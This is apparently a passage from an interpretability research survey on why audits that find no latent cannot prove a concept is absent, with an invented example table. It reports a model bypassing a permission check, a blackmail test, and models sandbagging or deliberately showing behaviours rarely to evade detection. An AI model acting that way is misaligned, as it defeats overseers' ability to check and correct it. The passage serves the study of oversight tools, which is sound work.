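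These are reports of something present, and none infers absence from a missing latent. Some conclusions come close, though. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system card's claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The paper points out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check otherwise. The claim also suggests that the model did not see the bypass as forbidden, which is effectively a claim of absence.

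Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, tested whether tools for interpreting activations help explain a model's behaviour. They gave an agent a transcript of a model doing something unexpected and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed the behaviour. They knew the answers because they had run the model on the changed prompts. Agents that could use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about activations did no better than an agent that only read the transcript.

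The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but both were usually visible in the transcript. The tools almost never showed that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated, so the tools might help more there. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Most case studies in system cards also omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to judge what the tool added.

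It is risky to conclude that something is absent because a tool didn't find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool found such awareness less often than the model stated it. They had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the tool found no sign of awareness even at tokens right next to the model's statement. Dictionaries work differently, but an auditor who uses them on a sample of tokens also risks missing something.

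A model might also deliberately show a behaviour very rarely. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes tests of this ability. If a model has it, finding nothing in a few thousand transcripts is even weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent.

In a game about sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that linear probes and SAEs helped to identify the sandbagging but were fragile and easily confounded.

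### Claims that a concept has been erased

Some developers edit a model to remove a concept and then claim the concept is gone. This is common for image generators, which can produce nudity, copyrighted characters or imitations of an artist's style. The usual check is to prompt the model for the concept and see whether it appears in the images.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found that this check is not enough. They tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts. In many cases, the edited model no longer produced the concept when asked, but produced it again after the researchers intervened on its activations. This happened mostly with everyday objects and nudity, and less with artistic styles and copyrighted material.

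The test doesn't prove that the edited model still stored the concept. The intervention used information from the original model, so it may have supplied part of what the edit had removed. Some of the images also showed only a texture or a part of the concept. When the concept didn't return, the result applied only to the interventions tested.

A developer can therefore say that an edited model did not produce the concept on a given set of prompts, and whether certain attempts to restore it succeeded. Neither test is enough to say that the concept has been erased.

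### Wording a negative result

Wu and Che suggest a template for reporting audit findings. It covers a one-sentence claim, the latents involved, the model's behaviour, the effect of interventions, and the scope, including the layer, the text and any unresolved caveats. A negative result identifies no latent, so readers can judge it only by the quality of the search.

Suppose an auditor searches a language model for the concept of disguised advertising, which is paid promotion presented as honest advice. The numbers in this example are invented. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

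| What to report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 24 of 40 |
| Width | 262,144 latents, of which 231,000 are live |
| L0 | 110 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens, half web pages and half chats, without the first token of each text |
| FVU | 0.19, or 0.27 without the dominant direction |
| Loss when spliced | Rises from 2.10 to 2.21 |
| Best latent, or group of up to 20 | 0.52 on 400 new passages |
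| Probe on the activation | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reconstruction | 0.51 |
| Probe on the residual error | 0.52 |
| Detection limit | Found 18 of 20 planted concepts at one token in 100,000, and 9 of 20 at one in a million |

It would be easy to summarize this as "the model has no concept of disguised advertising". The auditor could instead write:

> In activations taken after layer 24, we found no latent, and no group of up to 20 latents, that distinguished disguised advertisements from honest recommendations in 400 new English passages. Linear probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the residual error did no better than guessing. The same search found 18 of 20 planted concepts that occurred once in 100,000 tokens of the dictionary's training text, but only 9 of 20 that occurred once in a million. We did not test other layers, other languages or non-linear probes.

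The table should accompany this statement so that readers can check whether the dictionary suits the concept. They also need to know how the auditor planted the 20 concepts and roughly how common disguised advertisements are in the training text. If these advertisements occur about once in 100,000 tokens, the auditor can be 95% confident that the search finds at least 71% of similar concepts. A reader who started with a 50% probability that the layer represents the concept should then lower it to about 22% or less. If the advertisements occur once in a million tokens, the search finds only about 45% of such concepts, and the probability falls only to about 35%.

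If the model can define disguised advertising and give good examples, the short statement is false, but the longer one is still true because it describes only what the search found at one layer.

If the probes on the activation and the residual error had both scored 0.90, the auditor would have to report that the dictionary missed the concept, even if every other figure in the table were the same.
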